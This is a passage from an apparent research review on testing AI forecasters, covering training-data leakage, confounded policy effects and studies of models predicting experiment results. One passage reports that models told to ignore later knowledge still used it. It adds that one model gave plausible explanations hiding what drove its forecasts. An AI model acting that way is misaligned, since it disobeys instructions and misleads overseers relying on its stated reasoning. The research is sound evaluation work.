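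*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) kept the live web but added a second model that screens each search result before the forecaster reads it. An audit found later information in only 1.37% of the results that passed. The forecaster can receive up to 20 results per attempt, so at that rate about one leaked result would still get through for every four attempts that used all 20.

### Questions that give away the answer

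Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that this question is useless in a backtest run in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model that works out when the test is taking place can answer correctly without forecasting anything. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

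The same flaw could easily appear in a test about rental caps. If a city passed a cap two years ago, the question "will tourist-tax income fall below its old level within five years?" can only have resolved as yes so far. A test that includes only resolved questions would leave out every such city where the income has held up.

Questions written after the event can leak the outcome in another way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset built from news articles included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple programs that look for patterns in the wording could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

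The remedy is to write the questions in advance and use only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Bench to the Future 2 largely meets this standard.

### Why telling a model to ignore the future does not work

The easiest remedy for leakage from training data is to tell the model to pretend the date is earlier. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 98% of the quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, the same as before 2010. After the real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, although that figure is based on just six quarters.

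In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked for this problem without having to know what a forecast made without later knowledge would look like. They gave a model figures for American interest rates, inflation and growth, presented as current, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date, for example 15 May 2005, and the other gave the same statistics but dated them 15 February 2030. In both versions, they told the model not to use knowledge from after May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have the same statistics and older knowledge to work from in each case, so its forecasts should not depend on the date.

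The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, and all three models they tested failed. The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the real date of November 2008, the models usually treated the statistics as the start of a recession, but when the same statistics were dated 2030, they treated inflation as the greater danger.

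A model might also respond to the year 2030 itself, for reasons unrelated to leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev tried other future dates and found that this changed the forecasts much less, with a few exceptions. The models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their forecasts. Kimi-K2 often cited events it had been told to ignore, but DeepSeek-V3.1 frequently gave a sensible argument that mentioned no such events, even though its forecast still depended on the date.

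Instructions can reduce leakage. *ExAnte*, a benchmark by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), first checks that a model can recall an outcome and then tests whether it uses that outcome when told to answer from an earlier date. One task asks for a company's share price a year ahead, and an answer within 3% of the true price counts as a leak. GPT-4o leaked in 87% of cases when the prompt only set the date, but in 7% when the prompt also told it not to use later information. However, that instruction also increased the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts from $72 to $491, so the model may have avoided the remembered price by giving a bad number rather than by forecasting honestly.

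In another task, the model has to give the exact date of an event that nobody could have predicted, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. When the pretended date was one week before the event, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the true date 98% of the time despite the instruction. Asking it to check its own answer reduced this to 20%. In a third task, the model has to list notable research papers from before a certain date, and the leakage rate was at least 38% with every prompt. The models in *ExAnte* date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Accurate answers in the share-price task could also be honest forecasts rather than recall.

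Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen the outcomes, its answers cannot show how well it would have forecast without them. This would remain true even if models were better at following instructions to ignore the outcomes. The model may have remembered a correct answer instead of forecasting it, and a wrong answer may be a real forecasting error or an imitation of someone who did not know the outcome.

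### How much a small leak is worth

A model does not have to remember an outcome outright to gain from it. Suppose its honest forecast is h and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0 as before, is x. If leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way toward the outcome, the new forecast is

p = h + w(x − h)

The remaining distance from the outcome is p − x = (1 − w)(h − x). The Brier score squares this distance, so if the honest error was b, the new error is b(1 − w)². The gain from the leak is

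b − b(1 − w)² = b·w(2 − w)

This formula comes from *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). The table shows its results for a leak-free score of 0.20, which is about what a forecaster could get on Bench to the Future 2 by giving every question the same probability.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Share of the error removed | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.020 |
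| 0.1 | 19% | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.150 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.200 |

On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by only 0.020. A leak that moved forecasts a tenth of the way to the outcome would improve a score by nearly twice that margin. A 7% shift would be enough to bring GPT-5.4's own score level with Opus 4.6's. A ranking this close is therefore meaningful only if leakage is almost zero or nearly equal for both models, though this doesn't suggest that Opus 4.6's lead came from leakage.

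The gain is also largest for events that a forecaster without knowledge of the outcome would not have expected. Suppose a model without that knowledge would give a 20% chance that a rental cap leads to widespread unlicensed letting, and it does. Leakage that moves the forecast one tenth of the way to the true outcome raises it to 28% and improves the score on that question by 0.12. If the model would have given a 95% chance that listings fall, and they do, even perfect recall can improve the score by only 0.0025. A contaminated backtest therefore overstates a model's skill most on the unexpected consequences that matter most to the council.

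### Measuring the leak with twin models

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses a version of this check, removing questions that opened before the cutoff. It treats GPT-5.4's weaker results on the remaining questions as evidence that its score on the full set is too high.

But accuracy can also drop after the cutoff without any leak. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score, because their training data was a better guide to the world near the cutoff than to the world a year later.

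Zhang and Stadie measured leakage directly by deliberately adding it to a model's training data. They took two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and trained each further on 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The text included invented news articles about real forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated the outcomes, and the other's were identical except that they omitted the outcomes. Both copies therefore received the same background information, but only the first also received the answers. The researchers randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles to each of 988 questions.

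The copies scored about the same on questions that had no articles about them. A single article improved the informed copy's score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the gain. The experiment used only one base model and added the articles in a short extra round of training, so the gains may differ for text in a model's original training data.

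Zhang and Stadie also tested ways to measure leakage in models that nobody has deliberately contaminated. One method looks for a sudden change at the cutoff, on the assumption that genuine forecasting ability fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. In the twin experiment, it detected the planted leak but estimated it at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy had also become more likely to answer "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse.

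Another method compares the model's change in performance over time with that of a similar model that has no leak. If the two models are well matched, researchers can add the estimated leak to the Brier score to correct it, but a poor match produces false positives. For one Qwen model, comparison with GPT-5 showed no significant leakage, while comparison with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested a leak of 0.055.

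Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Its advantage over forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the questions came from before that date, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller drop that could have been chance. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but that test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so it would probably have missed a leak worth 0.038.

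### Looking for leaks in prompts and explanations

Other methods test for leakage using the text of a model's input or output. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how familiar a model is with a prompt by averaging the probabilities it assigns to the least likely 20% of the prompt's tokens. Text the model saw in training tends to contain fewer unlikely tokens, so a higher average suggests familiarity. If forecasts are more accurate on familiar prompts, memory is probably helping.

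They applied this to Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta, which rated 91,361 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. This difference was 0.077 points larger when the headline was one standard deviation more familiar to the model. As a check, they ran an older model, Llama-2, on headlines from after its release, and familiarity made no significant difference.

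The method takes little compute, but it requires the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which OpenAI does not provide. Familiarity is also an imperfect sign of memory. In earlier tests, this measure ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examined the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Their method splits the explanation into single claims and searches for the earliest date on which each claim was public. It then estimates each claim's influence by asking the model to forecast again with different combinations of claims. It measures leakage as the share of total influence that comes from claims that became public after the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting.

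They also built TimeSPEC, a system that uses these checks to prevent leakage. A model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast. If a supervising program finds a claim that is too recent, it removes the claim and the model searches again for older evidence. The final forecast uses only the question and the approved claims. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B on 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff.

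| Method | Influence from leaked claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept most of the benefit of search while removing most of the visible leakage, with similar results for Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 0.015 difference between the last two rows may reflect the value of the leaked information or of legitimate evidence that the checks removed by mistake. On another 827 questions, which resolved after all three models' cutoffs, leaked claims still had 17% to 19% of the influence when search was filtered only by date.

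This approach can only check what the model writes down, so DeepSeek-V3.1's plausible arguments about 2008 would have passed. The model that makes TimeSPEC's final forecast also still has the outcomes in its memory, even if they do not appear in the approved claims.

### Anonymised cases, date-limited models and fresh questions

Because leakage is hard to measure afterwards, researchers have also tried to prevent it. One approach is to remove names, dates and places so that the model cannot recognise the case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It even identified the company and quarter of a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from remarks about production delays and an order backlog. A model that failed to name the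 company could still have a useful memory of it. Anonymising a rental cap would also remove details that good advice depends on, such as the size of the city and the state of its housing market.

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Researchers have built such models, including ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which have a separate version for each year. But Eliseev and Seleznev note that all such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Gao and colleagues put ChronoBERT at 149 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ChronoGPT at 1.5 billion. Researchers can use these models to test whether a forecasting method works without leakage, but not to measure how well the council's assistant can forecast.

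The most reliable defence against leakage from training data is to use fresh questions for each new model. This takes a lot of work, because every new cutoff makes old questions unusable. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025, and all the questions in Bench to the Future 2 had resolved by that month, so the answers could have been in the training data. Ma and colleagues try to reduce this work by keeping a growing pool of old questions and giving each model only those that come after its cutoff. But models with different cutoffs then answer different sets of questions, and their scores can be compared only on the questions they share.

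### Why delayed effects make the problem worse

A steady supply of new questions is feasible when they resolve within three months, but not when the outcome is two years away, as with the effect of a rental cap on tourist-tax income. The forecast has to start after the model's training cutoff, and the outcome comes two years after that, so a clean test needs either a model whose training data ends at least two years before the test or a two-year wait.

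In December 2026, a backtest of two-year effects could use decisions from December 2024 at the latest. The training data of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ends early enough for this, but both are far behind today's models. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so it could not be cleanly tested on a two-year effect before May 2028.

An older starting date also gives web pages more time to change. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. *ExAnte* provides some evidence that an older date can instead reduce leakage. When GPT-4o was told to ignore information from after a pretended date, it still gave an event's exact date 38% of the time if the pretended date was a week before the event, but only 3.5% of the time if it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however,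 still did so 72% of the time at a distance of a year, so a long gap does not prevent leakage by itself.

Alternatively, researchers could ask current models about caps that cities are about to pass, store the answers in a public archive, and score them in stages as the figures for listings, hotel prices and tax income come in. None of those outcomes could leak into the forecasts. But the results for tax income would not arrive until the end of 2028, when few people would still be using the models tested.

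## Predicting the effects of actions rather than events

Waiting until the end of 2028 would remove the leakage, but testing an effect forecast would still be difficult because researchers can observe each city's outcome with the cap or without it, but not both.

A comparison of cities that passed a rent cap with cities that did not is confounded, because councils tend to pass caps where rents are already rising fast.

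### How a helpful cap can look harmful

Suppose that every city has either a hot housing market or a cool one, with these invented figures:

| Market | Chance that rents rise sharply without a cap | Chance with a cap | Share of cities with caps | Share of cities without caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.8 | 0.7 | 80% | 20% |
| Cool | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |

The cap lowers the chance of a sharp rise by 0.10 in both kinds of market. But someone who only compares cities with and without caps will observe these rates:

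With a cap: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

Without a cap: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Sharp rent rises are 26 percentage points more common in cities with caps because most of those cities already had hot markets. The rates for cities with and without caps are both correct conditional forecasts. To recover the effect of caps, we have to compare the two groups using the same mix of hot and cool markets. If half of all cities have hot markets, the chance of a sharp rise is 0.40 when every city has a cap and 0.50 when none does. This correction works only if we can tell which markets were hot, and if the cities that passed caps don't differ from the others in anything else that affects rents.

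A backtest might not reveal this mistake. The next table gives the expected Brier scores of four perfectly calibrated models that use different information, assuming that half of the cities have caps.

| What the model takes into account | Expected Brier score | Effect of a cap implied by its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of sharp rises | 0.2475 | None |
| Whether the city has a cap | 0.2306 | +0.26 |
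| Whether the market is hot | 0.1746 | None |
| Both | 0.1730 | −0.10 |

A model that uses only caps to make its predictions scores better than one that always predicts the overall rate, yet it would advise every council against a policy that helps. A model that ignores caps scores within 0.0016 of one that has their effect exactly right, which is less than a tenth of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Bench to the Future 2. The type of market changes the chance of a sharp rise by 60 percentage points and the cap changes it by only 10, so the score depends mostly on whether a model recognises the type of market. In many decisions, circumstances probably matter much more than anything the person asking can do.

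*PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses causal estimates to select its questions, but it tests whether models can forecast events rather than the effects of actions. It uses Pearl's "do" notation to estimate how much each event in the news changed the chance of a later outcome, and removes questions that the available news could not help to answer. The estimate assumes that one event directly influences another only within a fixed number of days, which would be hard to defend for a cap that takes two years to affect tax income.

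### When a forecast changes the outcome

So far, the forecast itself has had no influence on rents. If landlords read it, it might. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast for such cases as one that matches the probability of the event after the forecast is published. For a forecast F of an outcome Y, this means

F = P(Y | do(F))

Suppose landlords ask for higher rents when they read that rents will rise, so that the true chance of a sharp rise is 10% plus half of whatever probability the model publishes. The only correct forecast is then 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Its expected Brier score is 0.16. But if the model publishes 0%, the true chance falls to 10% and the expected score improves to 0.10. The incorrect forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. It is also better for tenants, which illustrates Boeken and colleagues' point that correct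 forecasts do not always lead to desirable outcomes.

Forecasting the outcome of each possible decision separately, as with the housing inspectors, can fix such problems if the forecast affects the outcome only through those decisions. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. Governments may pollute less because of these predictions, but this does not make the prediction for any scenario wrong.

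Conditioning the forecast on the council's decision fails if the decision and the outcome share a cause. Suppose councils pass a rent cap either when the model's forecast is alarming or when local rents are already rising fast. If a council passed a cap despite a mild forecast, its rents were probably already rising fast. The chance of a sharp rise in cities with caps therefore depends on what the model forecast, even though the forecast affected rents only through the council's decision. This confounding makes a conditional forecast a poor guide to the effect of a cap, and can also leave the forecast without a single correct value.

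Even without confounding, a wrong forecast can go undetected because the council acts on it. If a model wrongly predicts that rents will soar without a cap, and the council passes one as a result, nobody will see what rents would have done without it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, scoring the forecaster on both accuracy and how well the decision turns out avoids rewarding such errors. Some Covid-19 forecasters took a simpler approach and predicted only the next few weeks, before new public health measures could have much effect. That would not help a council that wants to know about the next two years.

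### Whether conditional forecasts fit together

Researchers can find some errors without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. If A is the passing of a cap and Y is a sharp rise in rents, then

P(Y) = P(Y | A) × P(A) + P(Y | not A) × (1 − P(A))

In the invented example, half of the cities have caps, so the overall chance of a sharp rise must be 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a model gives those two conditional forecasts but puts the overall chance at 0.30, at least one of its answers is wrong.

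*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind and measured violations by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The actual measure uses a more elaborate betting market, which penalises contradictions more heavily when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

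Paleka and colleagues applied the checks to eight models from 2024, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Models that broke the rules less often tended to have better Brier scores on events after their training cutoffs. For some rules, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Consistency can therefore give an early indication of accuracy on distant questions, and they published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. However, the correlation may exist because more capable models are better at both. When the researchers forced a model's forecasts to agree with one another, consistency improved on the rules they had enforced but not on other rules, and accuracy did not improve.

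These checks also cannot detect the council's main problem. The misleading forecasts, 0.58 with a cap and 0.32 without, have the same average (0.45) as the forecasts that give the true effect, 0.40 with a cap and 0.50 without. A model could give either pair and pass, although the first implies that the council should reject the cap and the second that it should adopt it.

### Randomised experiments as an answer key

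The cleanest way to learn an action's effect is to assign it at random. If a government drew lots to decide which cities would have caps, hot markets would make up about half of each group. The rates of sharp rises would then be about 0.40 with a cap and 0.50 without, and the difference would be the effect. We still wouldn't know what would have happened in each city under the other policy, but the other group would give a good estimate of the average.

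Governments rarely test housing laws with randomised experiments, but researchers have run thousands of such experiments on messages, payments, training and other interventions. A model can try to predict their results. It can get an effect's direction or size wrong, and correlation, the most common measure of success, captures only some of these errors. If three letters to landlords have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is twice the true effect.

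*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the study that drew the most attention to this question. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and about 105,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 the text that participants had read and asked it to estimate how people of various backgrounds would respond. To predict each effect, they subtracted the average simulated answer in one group from the average in the other, as they would with real participants. The predicted effects correlated with the true ones at 0.85, which was at least as good as the forecasts the researchers collected from people.

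Leakage does not seem to explain the result, because the correlation was still high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation was lower in a separate collection of 15 very large experiments, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the version of the work that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, points out that GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size. This matters little to a council choosing which of two letters to send, but it matters more if a letter is worth its cost only when it persuades at least 7% of landlords, and the model predicts 10% when the truth is 5%. If the exaggeration is consistent, halving every prediction would fix it, but the council would need results from similar experiments to know whether it is. Bickley also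 notes that averaging the model's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican respondents than for others.

Early results on single experiments were also encouraging. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and how people perceive one another. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for those of 119 human experts, and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

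Models seem to be worse at predicting when an effect will change than at predicting the effect itself. *The AI interviewer* describes a project by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Advice often depends on interactions. For example, a council needs to know whether caps work in a city like its own more than whether they work on average.

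### Predicting the results of field experiments

A field experiment changes something in people's ordinary lives, such as whether they receive a housing voucher, and records what they do, whereas a survey experiment records what people say after reading something. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested models on 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

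Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions, which numbered 1,261 after a manual check. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote an opposite version and a version in which there was no relationship. If the real finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. OpenAI's models then had to choose the real finding from the three. GPT-4o chose correctly 75% of the time with a simple prompt, and 78% when asked to think first about what would determine the answer.

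Random guessing would score 33%, but this is a weak baseline because picking the most plausible result each time would score higher. The test also covers only the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed numbers from the conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A model could score 100% without being able to predict whether the training was worth its cost.

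To check for leakage, the researchers looked separately at papers from 2024, which came out after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Accuracy on these was higher than for any other year. This is some evidence against leakage, but it is not conclusive, because economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it. The descriptions of the experiments also came from finished papers, whose writers knew the results. The researchers found no conclusions in the descriptions, but what a description emphasizes can still hint at the result.

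Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times. The models were nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. The errors were therefore mostly not random, and a user who got a wrong answer and asked again would usually get the same one.

The researchers suggest that the models struggle with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is weak. No topic made a significant difference by itself. Accuracy varied with the combination of a topic and the tone of the conclusion. The models did better on favourable findings about ethnicity than on unfavourable ones, and worse on favourable findings about ethical dilemmas than on unfavourable ones. For social norms, the link was significant only in GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o and the better prompt, none of these combinations was statistically significant at the usual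 5% level, and together the topics and tones explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. A council should take the 18% seriously, but it cannot tell from the topic of its question whether the question is in that group.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

The results of an experiment are usually unknown when people most want to predict them. People who use simulated participants therefore tend to check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones, which is easier. But realistic answers can still give the wrong effect. Suppose 50% of real residents support a cap, and 52% do after reading a leaflet. A simulation that gives 60% and 62% is ten points too high both times but gets the two-point increase exactly right. Another that gives 51% and 49% is closer to the real answers but wrongly implies that the leaflet reduces support.

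Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that this happens in practice, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change, or none. Three small language models received the profiles of real participants and predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers fitted two standard regression models to the real data.

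| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting individual answers, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the accuracy of the predicted answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the predicted effects.

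When the researchers gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects usually became less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour, produced less realistic answers than the examples did but cut the average error in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

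The regressions had an advantage because they had learned from real participants' data, which a council with a new leaflet would not have. The three language models were also small and old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. Leakage is unlikely to explain the poor results. The prompts only presented the messages as if the outcomes were unknown, but any outcomes the models remembered should have improved their estimates. The study's main point applies to better models too. A simulation's realism is not evidence that its predicted effect is accurate, so anyone who relies on one needs a real experiment to compare it with.

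Real behaviour seems especially hard to simulate. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4o and four open models to simulate participants in trials of ways to encourage vaccination. Without data from the trial itself, the models missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the effects varied erratically in sign and size. Extra training on related trials and surveys did not solve this. Training on a pilot sample of real participants helped the models predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where a questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. The predictions made the trial's estimates up to 15% more precise, but a simple regression on the same questions did about as well.

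### Decisions made in groups

A council and many of the bodies that react to its decisions are groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated groups respond to an intervention as human groups do. They reproduced three foreign policy experiments that earlier researchers had run with people.

In one experiment, participants chose how to respond to an epidemic, with the options described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Another tested whether people are more likely to think a military incident was deliberate when it kills more people, and the last tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, as equals in a group, or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice. GPT-4o simulated every participant, using profiles of real participants. For groups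 of equals, the researchers took the middle answer after discussion as the group's decision.

The simulation matched the human data in all three individual experiments on whether there was an effect and in which direction. For groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons. Six comparisons are too few to prove much, since random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have reproduced descriptions of these biases from its training data, since the biases are famous and the human results were published in 2022, before its training cutoff.

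The test was also easier than it sounds, because neither discussion nor advice significantly reduced the biases in the original experiments. A forecaster could therefore have done well by assuming that groups behave like individuals, without predicting how the discussion would go. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which interventions to test on people. They do not treat the sizes of the simulated effects as accurate, though they found that adding these effects to a small or unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate.

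### Trials of policies and development programmes

The strongest evidence that models can predict the effects of actions comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked directly for the size of each effect, without simulating people. The studies covered many interventions, including school phone bans, savings accounts in Kenya, mathematics tutoring in Sierra Leone and support for job seekers. After several rounds of screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

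Vivalt took more care over leakage than the earlier studies. Every paper in the sample first came out in 2026, and each model answered only questions from papers released after its cutoff, with no access to the web. For GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ends in April 2026, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt also searched for earlier traces of the results, found some in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and the press, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results might have been public. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the final sample but some from the excluded papers.

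To compare studies with different outcomes, Vivalt expressed every effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that is true of half the population. The table compares mean squared errors on the 862 questions, with each paper counting equally.

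| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast. Its forecasts also had little of the exaggeration found in GPT-4's predictions. When Vivalt fitted a line to the forecasts and the real effects, the slope was 0.86, close to the 1 that forecasts of the right size would give.

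The errors can fairly be called small only because most of the effects were small too. The square roots of the figures in the table give a typical error of about 0.15 standard deviations for GPT-6 Astra, while a typical effect was 0.20. Part of that error arises because each study measures its effect on a limited number of people. Where Vivalt could subtract this part, the typical error fell to about 0.12. The forecasts therefore contain information about the effects of actions, but an individual forecast can easily be wrong about whether a programme is worth paying for.

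The models also gave a range for each effect that was supposed to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 75% and 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A council might be able to act on a forecast with a narrow range, but a wide range would be a reason to run a pilot first.

The task may have been easier than giving advice, partly because some of the registered plans included findings from pilots. One plan, for a study of admissions to nursing homes, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Without the papers that had pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra still beat the average effect, by 0.023 to 0.038. Forecasts also tended to be better when the plans were longer, and few people who ask a chat assistant for advice write anything as detailed as a research protocol. Vivalt compared the models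 with simple rules, not with economists who had read the same plans, so the study does not establish whether the models are better than experts.

It is not clear why these results are so much better than those from the vaccination trials. Vivalt used newer models and asked them for effects directly, while *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* used older models to simulate one person at a time. The studies also measured different outcomes. Testing the same model on the same effects with both methods would help separate these explanations.

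The study has more important gaps on downstream consequences. Its questions included side outcomes, effects on particular groups and results from later follow-ups, but the main accuracy figures combine all of these, so a good average could hide poor forecasts of the later results. As in the backtests, the models also did not have to think of the outcomes themselves, so they would not be penalised for missing a side effect that no researcher had planned to measure, such as parents no longer helping with homework after a tutoring programme.

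Many trials also leave out the reactions of people outside them. Suppose the city held a lottery for its 2,000 licences and researchers compared the owners who won with those who lost. They would learn what a licence does for an owner's income but not what the cap does to rents, because the cap affects rents across the housing market that winners and losers share. To measure the effect on rents, they would have to compare whole cities. Of the 39 studies from which Vivalt drew the questions, 37 were randomised. The other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, by comparing changes in places with and without the policy. These two are the closest to the council's problem, but they are too few to show how well models predict effects of that kind.

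### From survey answers to later consequences

Because long trials are rare, a model's success at predicting quick survey experiments might be used as evidence that it can predict delayed consequences. This would be reasonable if the survey result were a good stand-in for the later outcome. The action would have to affect the later outcome only through what the survey measures, and the relationship between that measure and the outcome would have to stay the same when people act rather than answer questions.

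A model could predict perfectly how a letter will change survey answers and still recommend a letter that makes things worse. Suppose the city writes to the owners of its 5,000 short-term rentals, urging them to take long-term tenants. In a survey, the letter raises the share who say they will from 20% to 30%, which is 500 more owners. If only a quarter of those 500 follow through, the city gains 125 long-term homes. But the letter might also worry 200 owners who would have switched anyway, and lead them to sell to buyers of second homes instead. The city would then have 75 fewer long-term homes than if it had sent nothing.

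Li and Ji's climate data suggest that weak links of this kind are common. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action. Messages with larger effects on belief did not tend to have larger effects on action (a correlation of −0.03), and neither did messages with larger effects on support for climate policies (−0.15). These last two figures are rough because there were only 11 messages. The researchers took all of these measurements in the same experiment, and a gap of two years would give beliefs and behaviour much more time to diverge.

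Survey experiments are therefore good evidence that models can predict what people will say soon after reading something. They are much weaker evidence that models can predict what people will do, and almost no evidence that models can predict the city's tax income in two years. Field experiments are more relevant to these outcomes, but Chen and colleagues' results cover only the direction of effects, and Vivalt's do not separate early effects from late ones.

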